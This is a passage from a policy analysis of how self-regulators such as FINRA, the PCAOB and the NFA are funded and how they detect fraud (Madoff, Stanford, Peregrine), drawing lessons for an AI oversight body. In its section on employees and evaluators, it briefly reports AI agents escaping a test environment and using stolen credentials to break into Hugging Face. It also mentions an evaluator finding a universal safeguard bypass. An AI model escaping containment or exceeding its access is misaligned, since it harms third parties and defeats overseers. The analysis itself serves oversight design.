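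A brokerage that stopped paying FINRA would risk its membership, but firms can still influence the total they pay through the industry governors on FINRA's board, which approves the budget. FINRA returned $50 million of fees to its members in 2025 and another $100 million in March 2026. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) shows operating expenses falling by about 10%, to $1.22 billion, after a reorganisation in which some staff accepted payments to leave.

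FINRA had a large surplus, partly because heavy trading had raised its fee income, so the rebates don't prove that the board gave in to its members. But the board could have spent the money on more examinations.

FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, about half of what it agreed to return in rebates. Its budget assumes it will collect no fines, and staff pay doesn't depend on them. FINRA therefore doesn't need to fine anyone or win a given case to balance its books.

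FINRA's board or its finance committee must approve any use of fine money, according to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. The money may go towards education and training, systems needed to meet new legal requirements, rebuilding depleted reserves, or one-off projects that improve oversight or help firms comply. In 2025 fines helped pay for $10.4 million of tools for examiners, $9 million of compliance help for member firms and $4.8 million of investor education. Some of the fine money therefore returns to the membership as services.

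### How auditors withheld money from their overseer

Public companies in the United States must have outside accountants audit their financial statements. In 1977, after a series of scandals, the accountants' professional association set up a self-regulatory programme as an alternative to new legislation. Audit firms reviewed one another's quality controls, and a Public Oversight Board supervised the programme. About 1,200 firms paid for the board through their dues. On paper, it set its own budget and appointed its own members, according to the board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002).

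This independence failed when the board tried to examine the largest firms. The SEC wanted to know whether they had obeyed the rules that keep auditors independent of their clients, and the board planned special reviews of the eight largest. In a letter of 3 May, Brumbeloe (2000), who directed the association's section for these firms, told the board that the section would not pay for the reviews until the section and the board had decided that they would take place and all parties had agreed on a work plan. The board later called this a refusal to pay. The letter did not refuse outright, but its conditions gave the firms a veto over their own inspection.

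The five largest firms then agreed with the SEC on more limited reviews, but the board never managed to carry them out. Negotiations over a charter to make the board more independent lasted more than a year. The charter took effect in February 2001 and initially capped the board's funding at $5.2 million, though it allowed for more if needed.

In January 2002, weeks after the energy company Enron collapsed, SEC chairman Harvey Pitt announced a plan for a new regulator of auditors. He had discussed it with the profession but not with the board. The board voted three days later to disband, and it closed on 1 May. Pitt's plan was the immediate cause, according to *Accounting Profession*, a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, but not the only one. Charles Bowsher, the board's last chairman, told senators that the firms controlled its funding and had cut it off to restrict its work. Nobody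 can know whether the missing reviews would have made a difference at Enron, because they concerned auditors' independence, not the quality of particular audits.

### A levy that auditors cannot refuse

Bowsher's board wanted its successor to live on fees from public companies, so that the profession could never again withhold the money. Congress did much the same in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB to inspect and discipline the firms that audit public companies. Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a compulsory levy, the accounting support fee, which audit firms don't pay and so can't withhold. *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026) reports that the levy for 2026 is $306 million, of which public companies pay $280.3 million and brokers pay the rest.

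Congress can still abolish the PCAOB. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have done so and moved the board's work into the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the proposal did not qualify for the procedure that lets budget bills pass by a simple majority, and the final law left it out.

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget, so it could change the organisation without Congress. It removed four of the five board members and made Demetrios Logothetis the chair, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The 2026 budget of $362.1 million is 9.4% smaller than the previous one and cuts the chair's pay by 52%, to about $323,000. In November 2026 the PCAOB adopted a $350 million budget for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). If the SEC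 approves it, the budget will have fallen by about 12% in two years.

The PCAOB's priorities have changed too. It has proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August it was also planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

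King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes Paul Atkins, the SEC's current chairman, as saying that the levy "functions as a tax" on public companies and that the SEC must check the PCAOB's considerable power over audit firms. He has a point, because a regulator with a guaranteed income and no competitor has little reason to economise. The cuts don't prove that inspections have become worse, but an administration that wanted weaker inspections could use the same powers to get them.

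Taxpayers don't fund the PCAOB, but its levy isn't fully separate from the federal budget. The White House budget office applies automatic federal spending cuts to the PCAOB, which must hold back $20.6 million in 2026, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026). It can spend the money a year later. The SEC also fell behind in reviewing the PCAOB's budget when Congress failed to fund the government in the autumn of 2025.

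### An experiment with who picks and pays the auditor

The PCAOB's levy and inspections began together, alongside many other reforms, so researchers can't isolate the effect of either from its history. Better evidence comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator to change how factories got their auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

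Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports, and no auditor could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

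The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900, which covered the cost of a proper audit and a modest profit.
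- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors.

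Plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The difference, which was mainly in water pollution, depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. It shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings.

The worst polluters made nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The way the regulator enforced the limits probably explains this. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time when the plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when the plant was less than 50% above the limit. More honest reports seem to have changed a plant's behaviour only if the regulator was likely to act on them.

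The results can't be credited to payment from a central pool alone, because the researchers changed several things together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others. Auditors could have pocketed the higher fee if nobody checked their work, and checks alone would have done little while auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win clients. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this comparison over time was not randomised. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the people who repeated the measurements might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

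### If one developer stops paying

Hassabis expects an AI standards body to need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to hire leading experts and buy computing power for tests. If SAFA cost $300 million a year (an invented figure) and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paid equal shares, it would lose $100 million if one of them left. That would pay for 100 engineers at the salary of about $1 million that Thomas uses as a benchmark. To fill the gap, the other two would each have to pay $150 million instead of $100 million, for a body that no longer inspected their rival.

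With twelve equal payers, one departure would remove only $25 million, and the others could replace it by paying about 9% more. But a developer could also stay in the programme and withhold money, as the audit firms did in 2000 when they declined to pay for the reviews they disliked.

A $300 million reserve would let SAFA replace one founder's share for three years. FINRA's reserves came originally from the sale of Nasdaq, and its board aims to hold at least a year's spending. The founders could also commit several years' money in advance to a trust that they don't control, which would require no new law. They would have to let SAFA's staff decide how to spend the money, because otherwise they could still block particular inspections.

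### Dues, a levy or public money

Thomas would replace dues with a levy on the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. Foreign developers and users of open-weight models would then contribute whenever they used American data centres, and no single developer would have much leverage. The SRO would set its own budget with the supervisor's approval. The statute would fix the levy's minimum and maximum as percentages of spending on computing.

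Thomas gives no percentages. If that spending were $400 billion a year and the limits were 0.05% and 0.15%, all hypothetical figures, the levy would raise between $200 million and $600 million. The PCAOB's levy has no minimum. With one, a hostile supervisor could reduce the AI levy to $200 million, but only Congress could cut it further. The statute should also exempt the money from automatic federal spending cuts, or the SRO might not be allowed to spend everything it collects.

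The levy also has weaknesses. Google and Microsoft sell computing power as well as building models, so part of the money would still come from companies the SRO regulates. If the levy applied only to sales, Google could avoid it on the computing it uses itself, while a rival that rents computing power would pay in full. The SRO's income would also rise and fall with the industry's use of computing. If the SRO ordered a developer to stop, and that developer accounted for a fifth of the industry's computing, the SRO could lose up to a fifth of its revenue. A reserve would reduce that conflict, as would basing each year's levy on average spending over several years.

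Public money avoids these problems, since developers can't withhold it and it doesn't depend on how much computing they use. But it brings back the yearly dependence on Congress and the civil-service salaries that an SRO is meant to avoid. OpenAI's proposal also lets developers go ahead if CAISI runs late, so they would gain from a small appropriation. A levy with a legal minimum looks better for the SRO's inspections. Public money suits the supervisor, which may have to punish the SRO and should not depend on the SRO's members for funds.

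Fines should not fund the SRO, whichever source pays for inspections. The $1.1 billion penalty in the earlier example of a skipped wait would cover an SRO's $300 million annual budget for more than three years. If the SRO kept that money, members could lower their own contributions by fining a rival, and any developer that lost a case could plausibly say that the judges had wanted its money.

The choice of auditor needs its own safeguard. SAFA reportedly plans to certify auditors, but Gujarat's certified auditors still filed false reports. If developers can choose their auditors, one that finds too many problems may lose its next contract. SAFA could instead collect the audit fees in advance, assign auditors at random and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Few firms can test frontier models, and each would need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments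 of more than a year where auditors need this kind of preparation. Developers could agree to this arrangement by contract without waiting for Congress, but SAFA would still need a way to penalise them for violations the auditors found.

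## How violations are found

Even an auditor the company neither chose nor pays can miss a violation if it sees only the records the company provides. FINRA or its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage at least every other year for 20 years, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. None of those examinations uncovered his Ponzi scheme, which used new investors' money to pay earlier ones. Madoff confessed to it in December 2008.

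### Where cases come from

| Source | What it relies on | How a member can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Routine examination | A visit every few years, more often for risky firms | Choose which records to show; vote, through industry governors, for a smaller budget |
| Automatic surveillance | Trading data and firms' regular financial reports | Keep the activity out of the data, or file false reports |
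| Complaints | Customers who know they have lost money | Keep customers happy for as long as the fraud lasts |
| Whistleblowers | Employees willing to risk their jobs | Dismiss them, or sit in on their interviews |
| Outside auditors | A yearly check by a private firm | Hire a weak or dishonest auditor |

FINRA's computers processed an average of 884.9 billion market events a day in 2025. FINRA also assessed about 15,000 investor complaints and conducted or completed more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a specific concern. Members have little control over what customers and former employees report, and far more over routine examinations.

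The SEC pays for tips, but FINRA doesn't. In fiscal year 2025, the SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals and paid about $60 million to 48 whistleblowers, according to Orrick's *SEC releases fiscal year 2025 enforcement results* (2026).

### How often FINRA and the SEC examine firms

The SEC leaves most routine examination of brokers to FINRA, but it directly examines investment advisers, who manage clients' money for a fee. Its oversight of advisers therefore gives a rough idea of what brokers could expect from a public regulator.

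FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations in 2025, equal to about 30% of the roughly 3,200 brokerages it oversees. The SEC examined 2,362 advisers in 2023, about 15% of the total (Private Funds CFO's *SEC*). That share fell to 13% in the 2025 fiscal year, and the SEC expected it to be 9% in 2026 and 11% in 2027, according to Warrant's *The SEC's shrinking budget*, which takes the figures from the SEC's budget request. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) blames the decline on a shortage of staff. At the 2025 rates, a brokerage can expect an examination about every three years and an adviser about every eight, or every eleven at the rate expected for 2026.

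Money probably explains much of the gap, since the SEC depends on Congress for the funds to hire staff and covers about five times as many advisers as FINRA has member firms. A public agency funded by a guaranteed levy might do as well as FINRA.

FINRA also examines firms less often than it used to. In 2008 it had about 4,900 members and conducted more than 2,100 routine examinations a year, equal to roughly 43% of its membership, though it may have counted examinations differently then. In 2026 it began examining some lower-risk firms every six years instead of every four. Reese, who heads FINRA's examinations, presents this in *Strengthening Our Exam Program Through Innovation and Transparency* as a way to free staff for riskier firms, and says members' feedback informed the changes. That may be sensible, but Madoff's brokerage also had an excellent record with its examiners, so a good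 record doesn't prove that a firm is low-risk.

How often examiners visit matters less if they are unlikely to recognise a violation. Suppose a regulator examines 30% of firms a year and an examiner spots a well-hidden breach one time in five (an invented figure). The chance of catching it each year is then 6%. In the earlier example, where a developer gained $277 million by skipping a 30-day wait, the penalty would have to exceed $4.6 billion. Examining every developer every year would lower that to about $1.4 billion. An AI body with a dozen members could easily do this, or even keep examiners at each developer all year. It would be harder to give those examiners better evidence than the developer's own account.

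### Peer review and independent inspection

Accounting has tried both peer review and independent inspection. Under the profession's old programme, audit firms reviewed one another every three years. Deloitte & Touche gave Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, a clean report around the end of 2001, just as Enron was collapsing. The reviewers used a sample of Andersen's audits to test its general system. A separate committee handled audits that had led to lawsuits, so a firm could pass its review without the reviewers examining its most troubled audit.

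But peer review had some value. *The Credibility of Self-Regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) found that audit firms gained clients after reviewers gave them clean opinions and lost clients after modified or adverse ones. Companies evidently thought the opinions reflected audit quality to some degree. Most of the roughly 1,200 firms in the programme were small, though, so the result is weak evidence that one giant firm would expose another.

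PCAOB inspections replaced peer review for auditors of public companies, but they seem to have given clients less information. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that audit firms' market shares hardly changed in response to the inspection reports. The reports list faulty audits but don't give the firm an overall grade. By law, the PCAOB must also keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This means clients can't see some of the findings that would help them most in choosing an auditor.

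Inspections can improve audits even if clients ignore the reports. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) tests this for audits of companies' safeguards against accounting errors. DeFond and Lennox followed the same audit firms over time and compared those where inspectors found many deficiencies with those where they found few. After a bad inspection, auditors judged more clients' safeguards ineffective, including those of clients whose accounts were misstated. They also charged more, probably because they did more work.

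Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not because their governments refused access. All of them had clients listed in the United States. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might not survive, reported more weaknesses in clients' controls and allowed less manipulation of profits. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began. Countries that admitted inspectors may also have changed in other ways, but the comparison is fairly good.

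Lamoreaux compares having PCAOB inspections with not having them, and DeFond and Lennox compare bad inspections with better ones, so neither of these later studies directly compares the PCAOB with peer review. Together, the four studies suggest that independent inspectors can make auditors work harder and that published verdicts help clients choose between auditors. An AI body could get both benefits by using its own inspectors and publishing an overall grade for each developer.

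### How Madoff deceived his examiners

In 2009 FINRA's board asked four of its public governors to find out why examiners had missed the frauds by Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford. Charles Bowsher, who had chaired the auditors' Public Oversight Board when it closed, led the review. The published report (FINRA 2009) is unusually detailed about FINRA's own mistakes.

Madoff ran a real brokerage on two floors of a New York office building and the fraud on a third. He told FINRA that his firm traded only with its own money and with other dealers, and had no customers. The SEC had received complaints that he was secretly managing billions of dollars for investors, but it never told FINRA about them. The SEC closed its investigation after his firm registered as an investment adviser in 2006.

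Madoff's firm disclosed 23 clients and $17 billion under management on its registration form. FINRA ran the database that held this form, under a contract with the SEC, but most FINRA examiners couldn't open the records. Nobody compared the form with the one describing the firm's brokerage business.

A single examiner, whom his superiors considered skilled and thorough, inspected Madoff's firm in early 2007. He asked for bank statements and received those for the brokerage's accounts at the Bank of New York. Madoff kept the investors' money in an account at JP Morgan Chase, which did not appear in any of the records he supplied. The examiner toured the firm's two legitimate floors and saw no sign of the third.

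He did notice about $8 million in commissions, an odd source of income for a firm that claimed to have no customers. Someone at the firm, probably Madoff's niece Shana, told him that its London affiliate had paid the commissions for trades. He accepted this and didn't ask for records. In fact, Madoff was sending investors' money to London and back to disguise it as revenue. FINRA's software flagged a new type of income only if it exceeded 25% of a firm's revenue, and these commissions came to 23%.

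The examination took 78.5 hours. It found an error of $7,201.68 in the firm's calculation of its capital, which was more than $543 million, and some late or inaccurate reports of bond trades.

FINRA missed another clue at Cohmad, a small brokerage that Madoff partly owned and housed in his offices. Cohmad said that Madoff's firm paid it for carrying out trades, so the payments should have risen and fallen with the number of trades. But in each of eight months of 2005, the payment was exactly $581,150.17. Cohmad later admitted that Madoff was paying it to bring in investors.

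### Five warnings about Stanford

Stanford owned a bank in Antigua that sold what it called certificates of deposit, normally a safe form of savings. His Houston brokerage, a FINRA member, sold them to Americans. Between 2003 and 2005 FINRA's predecessor received credible warnings of possible fraud from at least five sources.

In September 2003 an anonymous insider wrote that Stanford's business was a "massive Ponzi scheme". An analyst in Washington had learned in training that certificates of deposit generally weren't securities, so he recorded that the regulator had no jurisdiction and passed the letter to the SEC. Staff in Dallas, who examined Stanford's brokerage, could see his entry in their database but not the letter, which they didn't read until 2009.

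The SEC's Fort Worth office sent Dallas a five-page warning in July 2005 explaining why the bank's results were hard to believe. The bank reported earning 12.4% in 2002, with at least 40% of its money supposedly in shares. World share prices fell by about a quarter that year, so its other investments would have had to earn about 40%. The brokerage's customers already held $1.5 billion of the certificates when the warning was sent.

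The Dallas office opened an investigation, but it soon narrowed to whether the certificates were securities. An examiner who wasn't a lawyer worked on the question with a paralegal, and an enforcement lawyer repeatedly told them that they weren't securities. A colleague in Washington consulted FINRA's general counsel's office in a call that lasted about five minutes. She didn't mention that the bank was offshore, which was probably the most important fact, and neither lawyer knew that $1.5 billion was at stake.

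Stanford's brokerage paid $10,000 over misleading brochures. Examiners left the certificates out of their next routine examination, in 2007.

FINRA's office in Boca Raton, Florida, then examined the brokerage's Miami branch. The Dallas office said there were "no red flags", but the director in Boca Raton had noticed Stanford's boastful advertisements and told his staff to investigate the certificates whether or not they were securities. The brokerage twice failed to supply details of the bank's investments. The work moved slowly until Madoff's arrest, when the director asked for more resources. In January 2009 his staff led unannounced visits to six branches on the same day. They learned that only Stanford and one colleague knew what made up most of the bank's claimed $7.2 billion in assets. The SEC sued the following month, and a jury convicted Stanford in 2012.

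### Peregrine's forged bank statements

The National Futures Association (NFA) is the self-regulatory organization (SRO) for the US futures industry, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises it. The NFA was responsible for monitoring and auditing Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker in Iowa, as CFTC (2012) noted in its complaint against the firm. In 2012, Peregrine told the NFA that it held more than $220 million of customers' money at one bank, but the account contained about $5 million.

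An audit raised questions about Peregrine's handling of customers' money as early as 1993. When regulators later ordered the firm to raise more capital, it falsified its accounts, according to farmdoc daily (2016), an agricultural economics site at the University of Illinois. Peregrine's owner, Russell Wasendorf, had the bank's statements sent to him personally. He changed the figures with a scanner and Photoshop, then gave the forgeries to his accounting department. In his confession, excerpted in Fox (2012), he wrote that he could forge a statement within a few hours of receiving the original.

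Auditors are supposed to catch false balances by writing to the bank. But Wasendorf changed the bank's address to a post office box he rented. When Peregrine's outside auditor wrote to confirm the balance, Peregrine's staff supplied the envelope, so the request went to that box. Wasendorf forged a bank employee's signature and confirmed his own false figure. The auditor should have found the address herself, and the CFTC permanently barred her from practising before it (CFTC, 2013).

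The fraud collapsed in July 2012, when the NFA required Peregrine to let it confirm balances with banks electronically, so Wasendorf could no longer intercept its requests. He attempted suicide and left a confession.

In 2013, the National Futures Association accepted all 21 recommendations from consultants who had reviewed its audits, covering how it hired, trained and supervised auditors (Hedgeweek, *National Futures Association adopts recommendations from analysis of Peregrine Financial Group audits*). Four senior executives gave up their bonuses but kept their jobs. RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* (2013), a critical blog post from inside the industry, complained that inexperienced auditors still worked under inexperienced supervisors. The most valuable change was probably electronic confirmation, because even a novice can use it.

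### Was it capture?

Madoff's ties to his regulator are an obvious reason to suspect capture. He had chaired Nasdaq, his brother Peter had been vice chair of the board of FINRA's predecessor, his son Mark had sat on its disciplinary appeals body, and his niece Shana served on a FINRA advisory committee in 2008. The reviewers looked for lenient treatment and reported no sign of it. They also found no sign that Stanford's brokerage benefited from hiring the former head of FINRA's Dallas office as its compliance director in 2006.

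Those findings deserve some caution because the reviewers were FINRA governors and their lawyers interviewed only current FINRA employees. But the SEC has no industry governors, and it missed Madoff too, despite specific complaints about him. In a report from the SEC (2009), consultants to its inspector general found that examiners never obtained trading data from an independent source, data that would probably have exposed the fictitious trades. Removing industry representatives from FINRA's board wouldn't have fixed that failure.

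Jurisdiction explains part of the Madoff case, because FINRA had no power to enforce the law on investment advisers. It explains much less of the Stanford case, since FINRA's Boca Raton office had the same legal powers as its Dallas office and used them. FINRA can also punish members for breaking "just and equitable principles of trade", even when no security is involved, but the Dallas director wrongly believed that this rule couldn't be enforced on its own. FINRA's reviewers recommended asking Congress for wider powers. FINRA had an interest in blaming its failure on a lack of powers, but the reviewers also criticised its training, records and databases.

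All three frauds worked because examiners relied on the firm for the evidence. The reviewers urged FINRA to end its "virtual total reliance" on members' data and check some of it with banks and other third parties. Capture may still have contributed indirectly. Members pay for examinations and prepare for them, so even honest members have reason to prefer short ones based on their own documents.

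### Google's rules for auditing developers

In Google's plan for FARO, audits would follow three rules:

- Auditors would work from predefined, standardised sets of documents, such as model cards, the summaries that developers publish about their models.
- A developer could respond to the findings and offer a plan for fixing them before the auditor finished the report.
- The final report would go to FARO in confidence.

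Auditors should be free to ask for anything relevant, question staff and run tests themselves. A standard set of documents makes developers easier to compare and reduces the risk of leaking trade secrets, but a developer could still provide complete records of the tests it wants an auditor to see and leave out a run in which the model behaved badly. The examiner who asked Madoff for bank statements had a standard list, and Madoff chose which bank's statements to supply.

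They also need a source of evidence that the developer doesn't control, like the bank in the NFA's case. A cloud company's records could show when a model was trained and whether the developer used enough computing power for the tests it reported. Google runs its own data centres, so its records wouldn't be independent in the same way. An auditor there could instead test a copy of the model and confirm that it was identical to the one customers used.

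A developer given the chance to fix problems early might correct a security flaw in days, without first fighting over the wording of a report. FINRA has offered firms preliminary findings in writing since March 2026, and Reese reports that most members who stated a preference asked for them. But under Google's version, a finding could disappear from the final report once the developer promised to correct it. FARO then couldn't tell that the same problem had come up three years running. The auditor should send FARO every original finding with the developer's response, and check later whether the fix worked.

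Secrecy is much easier to defend for details that would help someone attack or steal a model than for the overall result. The PCAOB's experience suggests that customers can't reward a careful firm if they don't know which firms are careful. FARO could publish a grade and a short explanation immediately, then release the technical details once the developer had fixed the flaw. The government supervisor should receive the full report at the same time as FARO, because otherwise it couldn't tell whether FARO was ignoring serious findings.

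Google intends these rules mainly for an early period, before FARO has agreed on standards for the models themselves. During this period, developers would also hire the auditors, a conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed.

Some outside testing already goes further. Gadinis notes that Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, found a way around its safeguards that worked on any request, and published the result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent a month this spring with unreleased models at four developers. But these evaluators had access because the developers agreed to it.

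### When employees talk to evaluators

Employees can tell an inspector which documents to ask for. Two former employees of Allen Stanford's companies told FINRA that he used his bank as a dumping ground for his failed investments, and that someone in Mississippi managed its portfolio. His brokerage wouldn't let examiners speak to current employees unless a compliance officer was present or on the phone.

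A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to agree on what employees may tell an outside evaluator. In July 2026 the company disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, which published a detailed report in late August.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

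Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and said he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. They also worried that the company's statements about them had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly.

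OpenAI rejects that account. It said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It gave no further details of the violations.

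The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. An employee can break a reasonable confidentiality rule while raising a genuine safety concern. A company that lets evaluators see its unreleased models needs to know that its staff won't pass on more than it agreed to share. But if employees can't tell what they're allowed to share, the cautious ones will say nothing, and the evaluator will learn less even if the company never meant to silence anyone.

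Securities law deals with this partly by taking the decision away from the employer. FINRA can require a member's employees to testify under oath, and an SEC rule forbids companies to impede anyone from reporting a possible violation to the agency. Brokerages must also file a form with FINRA explaining why a registered broker left. An AI SRO could require a similar form whenever a developer dismisses someone who has dealt with the SRO's examiners, and could question that person without the developer present. It would need clear rules on how examiners protect trade secrets, so that employees who follow those rules can't be accused of leaking.

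SAFA could write these protections into its membership contracts, though a developer could still escape them by resigning.

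## How often securities firms and brokers are punished

In 2025 FINRA expelled one of its roughly 3,200 member firms. Perhaps nearly all of them behaved well. Perhaps examiners missed the ones that didn't, as they missed Madoff, or caught them and let them off with a lighter penalty. The number alone can't settle this, because it depends on three things at once:

sanctions = violations × share detected × share of detected violations punished

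Suppose brokers commit 100 violations, and a strict regulator detects half of them and punishes half of those it detects. It imposes 25 sanctions and leaves 75 violations unpunished. Now suppose brokers under a lax regulator commit 1,000 violations, and it detects a tenth of them and punishes a quarter of those it detects. It also imposes 25 sanctions, but leaves 975 violations unpunished.

FINRA warns in its *Key Statistics* that formal actions reflect only part of its enforcement work, since many investigations end with no action or an informal one. FINRA also referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators and law enforcement in 2025, and its totals leave out any penalties those agencies imposed. Eckert and Paredes want FINRA to adopt a policy that calls enforcement statistics an "imperfect indication" of success. They are right, though the policy would also be convenient for FINRA because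 its numbers are falling.

### FINRA's record since 2016

| Year | New disciplinary actions | Fines ($m) | Restitution ($m) | Firms expelled | People barred | People suspended | Member firms | Registered representatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 176 | – | 24 | 517 | 727 | – | – |
| 2017 | – | 64.9 | 66.8 | 20 | 492 | 733 | 3,726 | 630,261 |
| 2018 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 3,607 | 629,529 |
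| 2019 | – | 39.5 | 27.9 | 6 | 348 | 415 | 3,517 | – |
| 2020 | 808 | 60.7 | 25.2 | 2 | 246 | 375 | 3,435 | about 617,000 |
| 2021 | 782 | 97.9 | 47.0 | 1 | 269 | 386 | about 3,390 | 612,392 |
| 2022 | 743 | 64.4 | 26.2 | 7 | 227 | 328 | 3,378 | 620,882 |
| 2023 | 610 | 103.2 | 7.5 | 5 | 178 | 257 | – | – |
| 2024 | 730 | 75.6 | 24.0 | 4 | 182 | 354 | – | 634,498 |
| 2025 | about 625 | 77.6 | 17.1 | 1 | 187 | 235 | 3,184 | 639,723 |

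Dashes mark missing figures. Registered representatives are the brokers and other staff FINRA licenses. Restitution is money an offender must pay back to customers.

The sanction figures come from *Key Statistics*, the 2025 annual report, and FINRA's *2017 Annual Financial Report* and *2019 Annual Financial Report* (2020). Those for 2016 come from InvestmentNews' *Finra restitutions more than doubled in 2017, disciplinary actions study finds*, which uses the law firm Eversheds Sutherland's count of fines. Ascent RegTech's *FINRA Progress Report* (2026) gives a fall of 14.4%, which implies the figure of 625 actions in 2025.

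Membership figures for 2017 to 2019 come from InvestmentNews' *Number of B-Ds, reps registered with Finra falls again*, those for 2020 from InvestmentNews' *Finra records $19.8 million profit in 2020*, and those for 2022 from Financial Planning's *A 'kinder, gentler' FINRA*. Later figures come from FINRA and InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates* (2026).

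The table's fines for 2020 to 2024 include cases that FINRA resolved on behalf of stock exchanges. FINRA's annual report seems to count fines more narrowly, and it shows them rising by $11.6 million in 2025, or about 18%, which is a much larger rise than the table shows.

For 2025, the rates work out as follows:

- Bars: 187 ÷ 639,723 × 1,000 = 0.29 per 1,000 representatives
- Expulsions: 1 ÷ 3,184 × 100 = 0.03 per 100 firms

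FINRA therefore barred about one representative in 3,400, or 0.29 per 1,000. In 2017 it barred 0.78 per 1,000 and expelled 0.54 per 100 firms. A single expulsion is too few for a reliable rate, but the 2021 to 2025 average of 3.6 a year is still only about 0.11 per 100 firms.

Dividing by the number of representatives gives an imperfect rate because FINRA can bar people who have already left the business. FINRA also bars people through an expedited procedure, often because they ignored its requests for information, so a bar doesn't always mean it proved that a broker cheated a customer. Tierney (2024) distinguishes this procedure from ordinary disciplinary cases.

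### Why the numbers fell

Part of the apparent fall comes from differences in counting methods. Eversheds Sutherland, which compiles its own statistics from FINRA's monthly reports, news releases and databases, reported that bars fell by 59%, from 517 in 2016 to 214 in 2017. FINRA's own total for 2017 was 492. The 2016 figure probably came from FINRA and the 2017 figure from Eversheds's narrower count, which would explain most of the drop. The counts still differed in 2019, when Eversheds counted 198 bars, according to ThinkAdvisor (2020), and FINRA counted 348.

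Disciplinary action has still declined over the long term. The number of bars FINRA imposed fell by 64% between 2016 and 2025. Eversheds's count of disciplinary cases fell by the same proportion, from 1,201 to 431. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) reports the second figure.

The decline began from a high point because cases had surged after the 2008 financial crisis. Fede's *FINRA Disciplinary Review* put the number of people barred or suspended at about 1,200 in both 2014 and 2015. In 2025 it was 422. Some of the worst brokers may have left the industry in those earlier years, so there were fewer to punish later.

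The industry didn't shrink enough to explain the change. FINRA oversaw more representatives in 2025 than in 2017. The number of firms fell by 15% over that period, but expulsions fell by 95%.

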